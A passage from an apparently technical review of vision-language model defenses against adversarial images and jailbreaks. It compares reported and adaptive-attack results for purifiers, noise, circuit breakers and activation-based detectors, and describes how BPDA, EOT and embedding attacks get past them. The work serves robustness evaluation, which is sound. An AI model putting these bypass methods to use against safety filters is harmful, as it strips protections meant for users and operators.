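|---|---|---|
| No VLGuard training | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| VLGuard in the original training | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| VLGuard fine-tuning afterwards | 15.2% | 37.9% |

VLGuard lowered the rate by 20 to 24 points with an ordinary image, but by only 8 to 11 with an adversarial one. Zong and colleagues correctly stress that the trained models were still safer than the original. They had designed VLGuard for black-box attacks and left white-box ones to future work. However, the attack targeted toxic text in general and was not specifically designed to suppress refusals, so a more specific attack might work better. A toxicity classifier also reacts mainly to abusive language, so it could miss politely worded instructions for a crime.

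Zhang, Mistry and colleagues attacked their own detector. The attacker had only black-box access and altered the input to lower its risk score while keeping the jailbreak effective. The figures below are for image attacks at the largest budget they tried.

| Model | No defense | Defense, ordinary attack | Defense, attack on detector | Same attack, hardened detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 67.6% | 33.9% | 61.7% | 53.8% |
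| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63.9% | 31.6% | 59.1% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 25.6% | 46.8% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.9% | 24.4% | 46.4% | 39.8% |
| Kimi-VL | 51.3% | 24.5% | 47.3% | 40.5% |

The attack canceled 66% to 85% of the defense's benefit. On four of the five models, the defense ended up within 6 points of no defense, although Zhang, Mistry and colleagues say it "degrades gracefully". The hardened detector recovered some of the loss. The team deserves credit for running this test, but they did not run it on AdaShield or ECSO, so the team's ranking of the defenses holds only for attacks that ignore the defense.

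AdaShield and ECSO have similar weak points. AdaShield adds no safety instruction to an input that resembles none of its stored attacks, and ECSO keeps the image if the VLM judges its own answer harmless. An attacker who could influence either decision would bypass that defense. The detector's failure makes this a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed against AdaShield or ECSO, which make the decision differently.

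### The six checks

The table below applies the six checks to each defense. The ECSO entries describe the test by Zhang, Mistry and colleagues. The entries for MLLM-Protector, the example of a guard model, describe the test by Wang and colleagues.

| Check | AdaShield | VLGuard | ECSO | MLLM-Protector | Benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knew the defense | No | In one test | No | No | In one test |
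| Strong attacks, run until they stopped improving | No | Strong attacks, but no sign that they had finished | No | No | Success still rising at the largest budget |
| Gradient masking | No test | No test | No test | No test | Only one sign checked: larger budgets did help |
| Threat model | Content-based attacks | Black-box attacks | FigStep, and pixel changes up to 16/255 | Content-based attacks | FigStep, and pixel changes up to 16/255 |
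| Cost to harmless use | MM-Vet: 36.8 to 36.3 on LLaVA | Small on general tests, larger on alarming wording | General tests: 72.1 to 69.7 on Qwen3-VL-8B | MM-Vet: 50.0 to 44.0 on CogVLM | General tests: 72.1 to 71.5 on Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Judge | Keywords that the defense asks for, plus GPT | Keywords, Llama Guard and people | GPT-5 | Keywords, plus GPT | GPT-5 |

Most of the drawbacks in the table were measured with general tests, which rarely include harmless requests that look risky. The benign-example defense especially needs testing on such requests, because its detector was trained on 520 harmful requests written by GPT-5 and 520 everyday questions about pictures, with few cases in between.

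Gradient masking deserves more attention than it has received, because three of these defenses contain steps that block gradients. ECSO converts the image's content into a written description, and gradients don't flow through a choice of words. AdaShield switches between stored instructions. The benign-example defense switches at fixed thresholds, as the rounding does in the one-pixel example.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues ran into this obstacle themselves, because they needed gradients to choose their thresholds. During training, they replaced the switch with a smooth curve. If $u$ is the risk score, $\tau_\ell$ and $\tau_u$ are the thresholds, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the curve is

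$$g(u) = \sigma\big(\kappa(u-\tau_\ell)\big)\,\sigma\big(\kappa(\tau_u-u)\big)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply it rises and falls. An attacker with white-box access could use the same curve for BPDA.

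## Do noise and image purification stop an attacker who expects them?

Noise and image purification stop many adversarial images made without these defenses in mind. They usually still offer some protection against an attacker who expects them, but less than the first tests suggested. The amount is hard to measure because random noise and long cleaning procedures make gradients difficult to compute. The reported robust accuracy of DiffPure, a well-studied purifier, fell from 71% in 2022 to 46% by 2024, although the defense had not changed.

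### Adding noise and removing it again

DiffPure comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) and cleans an image before a classifier sees it. It uses a diffusion model, which generates realistic images by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. DiffPure first adds noise to the incoming image $x_0$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

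Here $\eta$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as the number of steps $t$ grows. After the full 1,000 steps, almost nothing of the image would remain. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops after 100 steps, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is about 0.9. The diffusion model then removes the noise, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes as well.

On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 for each color value, about five times the maximum change of 0.06 that a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows. But the attacker's changes combine in one direction across the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, producing a shift about ten times larger than the noise typically causes in that direction. The noise alone therefore does not hide the attack, and much depends on what the diffusion model does next.

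More noise would hide more of the attacker's changes, but it would also destroy more of the picture. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary accuracy kept falling and robustness kept rising as the number of noise steps increased.

### Better gradients, lower accuracy

To attack DiffPure with PGD, an evaluator needs a gradient through about a hundred denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. Ordinary backpropagation takes too much memory because it stores the intermediate results of every step. The easiest workaround is BPDA, which skips the cleaning on the backward pass. Designers of several purifiers had treated BPDA as the strongest available attack.

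DiffPure's designers used the better adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every step. Lee and Kim (2023) pointed out in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* that this gradient is exact in theory, but in practice depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They replaced the method with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. Ordinary backpropagation through the surrogate fits in memory, though it gives only an approximate gradient.

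*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) computes gradients through the whole purification chain. It saves the image after each step, then works backward, rebuilding the calculation for one step at a time and discarding it before moving on, so memory use hardly grows with the length of the chain. To deal with vanishing gradients, it also adds a loss at intermediate steps that pushes each partly cleaned image away from the image that had the same noise level while noise was being added. The paper reports that this lowered robust accuracy by over 20% on CIFAR-10 compared with earlier attacks, and by over 10% on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

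Li and colleagues also computed the full gradient. They ran 200 steps of PGD and averaged over 20 random draws at each step, as in EOT. The table gives the figures they collected for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Evaluation | How it obtained gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Skipped the cleaning | 81.4% |
| DiffPure's designers | Adjoint method | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate with fewer steps | 51.1% |
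| Li and colleagues | Full gradient | 45.8% |

Lee and Kim's own paper gives 46.8% as its main figure for DiffPure, probably because the classifier or settings differed.

Doubling the number of random draws left the accuracy at 45.6%, and doubling the number of PGD steps left it at 46.2%, so this attack had apparently stopped improving. It takes a lot of compute. With 100 denoising steps per run, it needs about 400,000 denoising steps per image, not counting the backward passes.

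DiffPure's remaining robust accuracy looks real. It is close to the 44.0% that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept under AutoAttack, and DiffPure's ordinary accuracy of about 90% is slightly higher than that network's. But the long cleaning chain that made DiffPure so hard to attack may have contributed little to its robustness. Li and colleagues tried a version that adds no fresh randomness while cleaning, and its robust accuracy was 41.2% with 100 cleaning steps and 41.4% with one.

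Other purifiers lost more. GDMP, which also uses a diffusion model, had 75.6% accuracy under BPDA and 24.1% under Lee and Kim's attack. DISCO, which cleans images with a different kind of network, fell from 47.2% to zero. SODEF's underlying classifier kept 53.7% accuracy with no purifier. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.8% under adjoint gradients, but with exact gradients, accuracy was only 49.3%, lower than without SODEF.

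Two attacks that had exposed weaknesses in many earlier defenses were too weak against DiffPure. Testing with BPDA overstated DiffPure's accuracy by about 35 points. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, even with Lee and Kim's better gradients, but only 46.8% under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim recommend testing this type of defense with PGD and EOT, using the full gradient wherever memory allows.

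### Purifiers and detectors for vision-language models

Several VLM defenses use the same idea of disturbing the image, either to clean it or to see whether the model's behavior changes.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SmoothVLM, a defense against attacks confined to a patch of the image. SmoothVLM randomly changes pixels in several copies of the image and combines the model's answers. The paper reports that the patches remained sensitive to random pixel changes even under adaptive attacks.

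JailGuard compares a model's replies to altered copies of an input and treats strong disagreement as a sign of attack. CIDER removes noise from the image and checks how much this changes the image's match with the written request. Weng and colleagues and Jia and colleagues tested both detectors, but with attacks designed without the detectors in mind. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did the same, using both as baselines for its own defense.

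BlueSuffix (2024) purifies the image, has a language model rewrite the request, and appends a short safety text from another model trained to write it. Its main results also come from tests against existing attacks. A thorough test would optimize an image and a request against all three stages at once, because an attack that survives the purifier may still fail after the rewriting.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested jailbreak images at four perturbation budgets. Their baseline results show how much a detector's score can depend on the attack.

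| Defense | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 82.7% | 68.2% | 97.3% |
| CIDER | 20.9% | 17.3% | 10.9% | 94.6% |
| JailGuard | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

CIDER blocked most attacks that limited how much they changed the image, but almost none that had no limit, even though nobody had designed the unlimited attack to beat CIDER. A user trying to jailbreak a model has no reason to keep to such a limit. JailGuard did very well, but it increased the time for a reply from 3 seconds to 25. Against three other attacks, which altered the text as well as the image, it let through between 23% and 26% of attempts.

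Zhang, Ma and colleagues also tested DiffPure on VLMs, against images designed to make a model output a chosen text or leak its context. The attack success rate was zero in every test. None of these images had been optimized through the purifier, so the result is only weak evidence that DiffPure would stop an attacker who expects it.

The purifier also made written text hard to read. When shown a wine list and asked for the total price of two bottles, the undefended model correctly answered $249.98, but with DiffPure it answered $233.98. This problem is hard to avoid, because a purifier strong enough to erase a typed instruction would probably make menus and price lists unreadable too.

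### Noise against an attacker who averages

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested plain random noise as a defense against a much stronger attack. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B, with its ordinary CLIP image encoder, to caption pictures and answer questions about them, and attacked it at 8/255. Their attack tries pushing the model away from each of several correct answers, drops the images it has already broken, and runs again on the rest at higher numerical precision. With no defense, the attack cut the model's average accuracy on four sets of questions from 54.6% to zero and made its captions almost worthless.

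Malik and colleagues then added random noise to each image before the model saw it. They let the attacker use EOT, which averages over many noisy copies of the image, with a range of noise that included the amount the defense used. The defense still raised performance under attack from near zero to levels comparable with models that have adversarially trained image encoders, and ordinary performance stayed largely intact.

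They explain this by measuring how the encoder represents each image. Noise moved the representation of an adversarial image much more than that of a clean one, and moved it back toward the clean version. As the noise increased, the similarity between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction. Apparently the attack had pushed the image into a position that random changes easily disturb. With a robustly trained model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so noise could raise it only slightly.

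The same paper says that these gains "do not extend to fully white-box adaptive adversaries", so it presents noise as a practical black-box defense. Whether that label answers the objection depends on what the attacker lacks. This "black-box" attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients. The paper's introduction says the attacker doesn't know what the user does to the image before the model sees it, but in the noise experiment the attacker lacks only the particular random draw of noise.

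Hiding the random draw is reasonable, because an operator can make a new one for every image. If a "fully white-box" attacker is one who knows the draw in advance, the label is a fair answer to the attack, because an operator can keep the draw secret. But if the phrase means an attacker who knows only the method and attacks it more skillfully, the label doesn't excuse the defense, because that attacker has no more information than the one who used EOT.

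Relying on attackers not knowing that the system adds noise is harder to justify. Noise is one of the first defenses an attacker would suspect, and EOT takes little effort to try. Someone who can query the system may also notice that it gives different answers for the same image.

The label is most useful when an outsider plants an image for someone else's model to read. The outsider may get only one attempt, and an image that fails under most noise draws will probably fail on that attempt. A user trying to jailbreak a model can submit the same image repeatedly. If it works for only one draw in twenty, 60 attempts have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The noise experiment measured captions and answers, where the defense succeeds by restoring the right output most of the time. That is an easier standard than preventing every harmful reply, so the result does not transfer directly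 to jailbreaks.

Malik and colleagues also re-tested changes to the prompt. An earlier study, which used a single run of Auto-PGD, had found that warning the model about a possible attack, or putting random words before the request, made VLMs more robust. Under the stronger attack, the same changes gave only marginal gains on the ordinary model.

### What other papers from 2026 ran

Zhang, Ma and colleagues remove parts of the image after the encoder has processed it. They noticed that a successful attack often depends on a few image tokens. Blanking most groups of tokens made no difference, while blanking certain small groups stopped the attack. Their defense, Gradient Token Masking, gives each token $e_j$ a score for its influence on $h_1$, the model's internal state just before it writes the first word:

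$$s_j = \big\|\nabla_{e_j} \|h_1\|_2\big\|_2$$

It then replaces the highest-scoring 5% of tokens with zeros. On the jailbreak images in the table above, it cut the ASR to between 0% and 0.9%.

The paper leaves adaptive attackers to future work in its conclusion but tests three adaptive attacks in an appendix. One spreads the attack over more tokens by penalizing high scores. Another applies the real mask at every step and optimizes the tokens that remain. The third replaces the mask with a smooth version so that gradients can pass through it.

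| Budget | No defense | Defense, ordinary attack | Attack that spreads out | Attack with the mask applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32/256 | 82.7% | 0.9% | 4.6% | 19.1% |
| 64/256 | 68.2% | 0% | 26.4% | 31.8% |

At the larger budget, the best adaptive attack removed almost half of the defense's benefit, and the true loss is probably greater. Without the defense, the attack success rate fell from 82.7% to 68.2% when the budget doubled, so the search failed to find attacks that existed. The adaptive attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and there is no evidence that they had stopped improving.

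The third attack made no meaningful progress in 10,000 steps. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest that the smooth mask's gradient conflicts with the attack's gradient. Even if so, an attack whose loss never improves has not tested the defense. They could have used the smooth mask only on the backward pass, as in BPDA, or checked whether the attack could find a weakness they had planted.

*Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense for a CLIP classifier, which chooses a label from a list and doesn't write text. The method uses the label text to adjust how the encoder processes the image, then uses the result to adjust the text. It does this for 32 randomly altered views of the image and combines the answers.

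In an appendix, Liu, Liu and colleagues argue that the defense does not mask gradients, because every component is differentiable and the method does not rely on "randomized obfuscation". But differentiability does not rule out masking: defensive distillation was differentiable, and its gradients still vanished. The defense's random views also introduce randomness, which they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, where they test the defense with EOT.

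Their EOT results undercut the argument. The table shows robust accuracy at 1/255 for a model tuned on 16 examples per class.

| Dataset | Main result, PGD | One random sample per step | EOT with four samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 57.6% | 22.9% | 19.3% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 92.0% | 68.6% | 60.4% |

Most of the drop appeared with a single sample, before any averaging, so the main test must have differed from this one in some other way, perhaps in how it handled the random views. Untuned versions of the defense did worse in the main tests but better under EOT, with 28.7% and 73.1%. Liu, Liu and colleagues conclude that gradient masking doesn't explain their gains, because the defense still beat a competing defense, R-TPT, under the same attack. But that comparison doesn't rule out masking, since both defenses could mask their gradients.

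More restarts also helped the attacker. On a dataset of pet photographs, going from one PGD run to eight cut accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9%. Eight was the largest number tested, so accuracy might have fallen further with more.

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) changes the user's question and leaves the image as it is. A language model rewrites the question in several ways and splits each version into simpler questions, such as whether an object is present or what color it is. The VLM answers them all, and the defense combines the answers. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, under a PGD attack at 2/255, this raised accuracy from 45% to 75% on a set of questions about photographs.

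Xu and colleagues also ran three versions of EOT, which averaged over the rewritten questions, the simpler ones, or both. Accuracy under the defense was still 70% to 74%. Although these attacks targeted the defense, they may not have been much stronger against it. Averaging over the rewritten questions lowered the defended model's accuracy by 3 points and the undefended model's by 4. Averaging over both kinds of question lowered the defended model's accuracy less than averaging over either kind alone.

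Other results from the same paper suggest a weak attack. At 8/255, the undefended model answered 39% of the questions correctly. The strongest attack by Malik and colleagues reduced the same model's accuracy on the same dataset to zero. The scores are not fully comparable, because accuracy with no attack also differed. In the test by Xu and colleagues, JPEG compression alone raised accuracy from 45% to 68%, although Athalye and colleagues had broken that defense in 2018. If a defense with a known break recovers 23 points, the 30 points from rewriting questions are weak evidence of protection against a better attacker.

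### The six checks

The table covers DiffPure as Li and colleagues re-tested it on CIFAR-10, and the four defenses from 2026 as their own designers tested them.

| Check | DiffPure | Random noise | Token masking | Closed-loop prompting | PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker knew the defense | Yes | Knew the noise range, but not the draw | Yes, in an appendix | Yes | Yes |
| Strong attacks, run until they stopped improving | Yes, for PGD with EOT | Strong, but a better attack succeeds | No | No, accuracy still falling at eight restarts | No, signs of a weak attack |
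| Gradient masking | Found, then reduced with full gradients | EOT | Smooth mask tried, but the attack made no progress | Argued from the design; EOT with up to four samples | EOT over the questions |
| Threat model | White-box, 8/255 | Weights known, noise draw secret, 8/255 | White-box, up to 64/256 | White-box, mostly 1/255 | White-box, 2/255 to 8/255 |
| Cost to harmless use | About 90% ordinary accuracy; slow | Small | MM-Vet: 62.3 to 56.8 | Almost none on average | Almost none in accuracy; over three times slower |
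| Judge | True labels | Reference captions and answers | GPT-4o mini | True labels | Reference answers |

The performance loss from token masking is easy to miss. The main text of *Localize and Neutralize* reports virtually no loss on MM-Vet, but the appendix gives the 5.5-point drop shown here. The appendix also reports a loss of almost 6 points on a test of recognizing very small objects in large photographs.

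In the table, token masking is also the only one of the five defenses tested against jailbreaks by an attacker who knew about the defense. The other tests measured wrong labels, captions or answers. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's refusal as well as what the model sees in the picture, so the same noise could work better or worse against a jailbreak than against an attack that only seeks a wrong answer.

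## Do defenses built on a model's internal activations hold up?

Most of the activation-based defenses that attackers have deliberately targeted on text models have failed, but hardly anyone has run a strong attack of that kind on vision-language models. Activations are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer for each token it reads or writes. Harmful requests tend to produce a recognizable pattern in these numbers, which a defense can detect or alter.

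As Derya and Sunar recount in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), earlier research found a "refusal direction" in each of 13 open chat models. At layer $\ell$, it is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones:

$$r_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding this vector to a model's activations made the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones.

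One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner evaded in 2017 read a network's internal layers. An attacker can evade such a detector by including its score in the attack's objective. Jailbreak detectors may do better because they look for harmful meaning, which a model presumably needs to represent to write a harmful answer. The 2017 detectors looked for traces of tampering, which an attacker could remove while still getting the image misclassified. But each layer computes thousands of numbers per token, and a jailbreak detector usually checks only a few combinations of them, so the model may be able to represent the same meaning in a form that the detector doesn't measure.

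### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, retrained models so that the activations that had led to harmful replies no longer did. They expected this to work against any attack, because a model should need similar activations to write a harmful reply whatever the attack.

The method starts with two identical copies of a model. One stays frozen, and the other learns through small added weight matrices. Training uses harmful examples $x_s$ and examples of behavior worth keeping, $x_r$. If $\text{rep}$ stands for the activations at chosen layers, the two losses are

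$$L_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(\text{rep}_{\text{frozen}}(x_s),\ \text{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_s))\big)$$

$$L_r = \big\|\text{rep}_{\text{frozen}}(x_r) - \text{rep}_{\text{new}}(x_r)\big\|_2$$

The first loss starts at 1, because the copies are identical. It reaches 0 when the new activations for harmful text are at right angles to the old ones. The second loss keeps the activations for acceptable text where they were. At step $t$ of $T$, training minimizes

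$$L = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)L_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_r$$

so nearly all the weight is on the first loss at the start, and the two have equal weight at the end. A model trained this way should refuse or become incoherent when it begins a harmful reply.

On text, average compliance across plain requests and nine kinds of attack fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B. The training had not included any of those attacks.

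For the multimodal test, Zou and colleagues retrained the language model inside LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and left its image encoder unchanged. They collected 133 harmful requests with pictures from HarmBench and MM-SafetyBench. A white-box PGD attack then altered each picture over 1,000 steps, within a budget of 32/255, to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request. People labeled the replies.

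| | Original model | With a safety prompt | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, no attack | 77.4% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Compliance, PGD | 91.0% | 96.2% | 14.3% |
| LLaVA-Wild (visual chat score) | 79.2 | 75.9 | 79.3 |

Circuit breakers cut compliance under attack by 84%. The safety prompt worked well until the attacker used gradients, which made it useless. This test was better than most, because few of the VLM defenses in the previous sections were tested against a white-box jailbreak attack.

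A stronger attack might still do better. PGD raised the number of requests that the defended model answered from 3 to 19, but Zou and colleagues tried only one budget and one number of steps, and they don't report whether the attack had stopped improving. The attack's objective also favored the defense, because it rewarded only an agreeable opening, and circuit breakers are supposed to interrupt the reply even after such an opening. PGD could therefore have fully met its objective without getting a harmful answer.

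The multimodal test didn't measure over-refusal. On 500 harmless requests from real users, circuit breakers raised the text models' refusal rate from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

Zou and colleagues also trained small classifiers to read the activations and stop the model when they detected harm. On Mistral, the better type of classifier reduced the average success rate of a smaller set of attacks to 14.3%, close to the 11.2% with circuit breakers. They pointed out that the attacker in this test didn't know about the classifiers.

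### Three changes to the attack

A language model converts each word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The most extreme attack in the original text evaluation could set those numbers directly to any values. It succeeded only 15.7% of the time on the Mistral model with circuit breakers and 9.6% on the Llama model with them. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious because in other fields an attacker with no limits on a continuous input should always succeed. Athalye and colleagues had listed the same warning sign for image classifiers in 2018.

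They made three changes:

- They replaced the raw gradient with its sign, because the original attack was very sensitive to the step size.
- They started the search from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's. With the original start, the models produced the target opening and then carried on writing x's.
- They collected a reply after every five steps, 20 in all, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

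| Attack on the embeddings | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| First two changes | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| All three changes | 100% | 100% |

None of these changes required tuning. Image researchers had already encountered similar faults, such as using raw gradients and discarding successful attacks. The third change makes the test easier for the attacker by allowing 20 chances per request, but a real attacker can try as often as they like.

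The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't show whether circuit breakers help against a weaker attacker. It does refute the claim that they are robust to this one. Schwinn and Geisler add that the attack is unrealistic for closed models, whose users can't set embeddings directly. They consider it relevant mainly to open models, and useful elsewhere as a sanity check. But Nasr and colleagues later broke the text version of circuit breakers with ordinary text, succeeding at least about 90% of the time.

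The embedding attack is less far-fetched for a VLM, because an attacker who has the weights can change the image embeddings that the language model receives by changing pixels. The attacker can't produce every possible embedding, because each must come from an image passed through the encoder. A successful embedding attack therefore suggests that a better image attack might work, but doesn't prove it.

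Apparently nobody has published a re-test of the multimodal version. The optimizer fault may not apply to it, since PGD normally uses the sign of the gradient already, but the other two faults could. A re-test could save replies throughout the search and check whether larger budgets bring compliance close to 100%.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield is a detector for text models that compares a prompt's activations with two directions. The "toxic" direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" direction separates jailbreaks from the same requests made plainly. If $s_t$ and $s_j$ are the two similarity scores, JBShield flags a prompt only when

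$$s_t \ge T_t \quad\text{and}\quad s_j \ge T_j$$

An attacker therefore needs to lower only one score. JBShield had reported a 0% success rate for attacks adapted to it, but Derya and Sunar found no detailed description of those attacks and no public code for them.

They built their own attacks on Llama-3-8B, using 100 requests from HarmBench. An attack that only suppressed the model's refusal succeeded at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield caught nearly all of its prompts. An attack that only lowered the toxic score succeeded 50% of the time, and one that did both succeeded 53.4% of the time. These rates exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate. Over all 100 requests, the last two attacks each succeeded 47 times, so evading the detector was apparently enough. In the strongest version, every candidate stayed above the jailbreak threshold but none reached the toxic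 one. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples left the success rate between 43.6% and 64.1%.

Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the activations match the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens, which gives a "fingerprint" $f$ of 15 numbers. It then computes the distance from $f$ to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of plainly harmful ones:

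$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average fingerprint, and $\Sigma$ describes how the 15 numbers vary together across the group. RTV flags a prompt that is far from both groups. It lets plainly harmful requests through, on the assumption that the model will refuse them.

With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts that had beaten JBShield. It was less reliable against two older types of attack that use fluent language, catching 72% of one and 58% of the other. An attacker who knew everything about RTV succeeded 7% of the time, and the search took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

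That 7% is probably too low. The average run used 514 of the 600 permitted steps, so many searches ended because they ran out of steps. The attack's formula also looks wrong. One term is supposed to pull the fingerprint toward the harmless group, but it is a constant divided by the squared distance, so minimizing it pushes the fingerprint away. This may be only a misprint, but in a pilot run the attack did best with the smallest of the five weights tried for that term, as you would expect if the term was hindering the attack.

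Derya and Sunar tested one text model against an attacker who could only add words. They leave attacks on embeddings to future work and note that such attacks have beaten similar distance-based detectors. An attacker using images would have some of the same freedom as one who attacks embeddings.

### HiddenDetect

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built a detector for VLMs from the words that models use when they refuse. At each layer, HiddenDetect converts the activations at the last token of the input into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary. It then measures how well those scores match a list of words such as "sorry" and "illegal". If $h_\ell$ is the list of scores at layer $\ell$ and $r$ marks the refusal words, the match is

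$$F_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot r}{\|h_\ell\|\,\|r\|}$$

The detector adds up $F_\ell$ over the layers that best separated six harmful examples from six harmless ones, and flags inputs with a high total.

Jiang and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, HiddenDetect scored 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigStep's images, higher than every method they compared it with.

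The harmless inputs all came from MM-Vet, whose questions look nothing like these attacks, so part of the task was telling the datasets apart. At least three of the six harmful examples also follow the formats of MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. The test included no images made with gradients and no attacker who knew about the detector. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial inputs may evade the detector.

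*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested HiddenDetect on two text models against attacks designed with full knowledge of how it worked. HiddenDetect caught 4% of the attacks on Llama 2 and none on Vicuna. On Llama 2, it flagged harmless prompts more often (9%) than these attacks. In a separate test, it caught 83% of attacks that were not designed to evade it. The other three detectors in the study caught between 0% and 28% of the attacks designed to evade them.

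In their tests on VLMs, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used only fixed attack sets. HiddenDetect's score is differentiable, so an attacker with the weights could try to lower it by changing pixels. The researchers also measured HiddenDetect's false alarms on harmless requests that look sensitive, and found rates of 23.4% on LLaVA and 11.5% on Qwen-VL. Their own detector did better, at 1.4% and 7.3%, but some of its reference examples came from the same benchmark as the test.

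That detector tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer. It caught 76% of adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. But it uses rankings, which have no useful gradient, so the attackers had to optimize stand-ins. All three they tried were based on gradients. A search without gradients would help show whether the detector is robust or only hard to optimize against.

Other VLM detectors have near-perfect scores on known attacks. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on LLaVA for each of five attacks, including the adversarial images of Qi and colleagues. An adapted version of an older detector, GradSafe, scored 1.0 on one of those attacks but 0.056 on another, meaning it usually rated inputs from the second attack as safer than harmless ones. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) found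 in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* that detectors that learn only what normal inputs look like often mistake unfamiliar harmless inputs for attacks.

### JRS-Rem

JRS-Rem, the defense Wei, Li and colleagues introduced in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (March 2026), corrects a VLM's activations instead of blocking the input. They argue that a jailbroken VLM often recognizes a harmful request but fails to refuse it. When they kept the written request openly harmful, the activations for harmless requests, refused requests and successful jailbreaks formed separate groups. Many of the harmful replies also contained warnings. Guo, Jiao and colleagues had found that images make harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, but Wei and colleagues attribute such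 findings to test sets that move the harmful words out of the text.

The defense uses the direction $d$ that leads from the average refused request to the average successful jailbreak, estimated from 50 examples of each. For every input, it works as follows:

1. Run the model with the image and without it, and take the difference in activations, $\Delta h$.
2. Measure how much of that difference points toward the jailbreak group: $s = \Delta h \cdot d$.
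3. If $s/\|\Delta h\|$ is more than 0.2, subtract $s\,d$ from the activations before the model starts its reply.

If an image shifts the activations by 10 units and 4 of them lie along $d$, the ratio is 0.4 and the defense removes those 4 units. It keeps the rest of the shift, which carries most of the information about the picture.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, JRS-Rem cut the attack success rate on HADES, a set of harmful requests with matching pictures, from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component in a random direction instead left the rate at 84.2%, which is good evidence that the choice of direction matters. When only the image conveyed the harm, the rate fell less, from 67.0% to 35.3%. JRS-Rem doesn't address jailbreaks that use text alone.

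An appendix describes a white-box attack by an attacker who knows the defense. The attack optimized a single patch, covering the top quarter of the picture, for 100 HADES requests at once. It used a smooth substitute for the 0.2 threshold, as in BPDA, and penalized triggering the correction. The best of three versions succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 12% for a patch made without regard to the defense.

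This test provides little evidence about whether JRS-Rem holds up against images optimized to beat it, because the patch may not have strengthened the attack. On the undefended model, the attack succeeded 79.0% of the time with the patch, while the same kind of pictures succeeded 84.9% of the time without one on the full HADES set. With the defense on, the best patch succeeded 14% of the time, close to the unpatched rate of 12.4%. The samples differ, but there is no sign that the patch helped the attacker in either case. A stronger attack would alter the whole picture separately for each request, and the testers would first confirm that it raised the success rate on the undefended model.

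### The six checks

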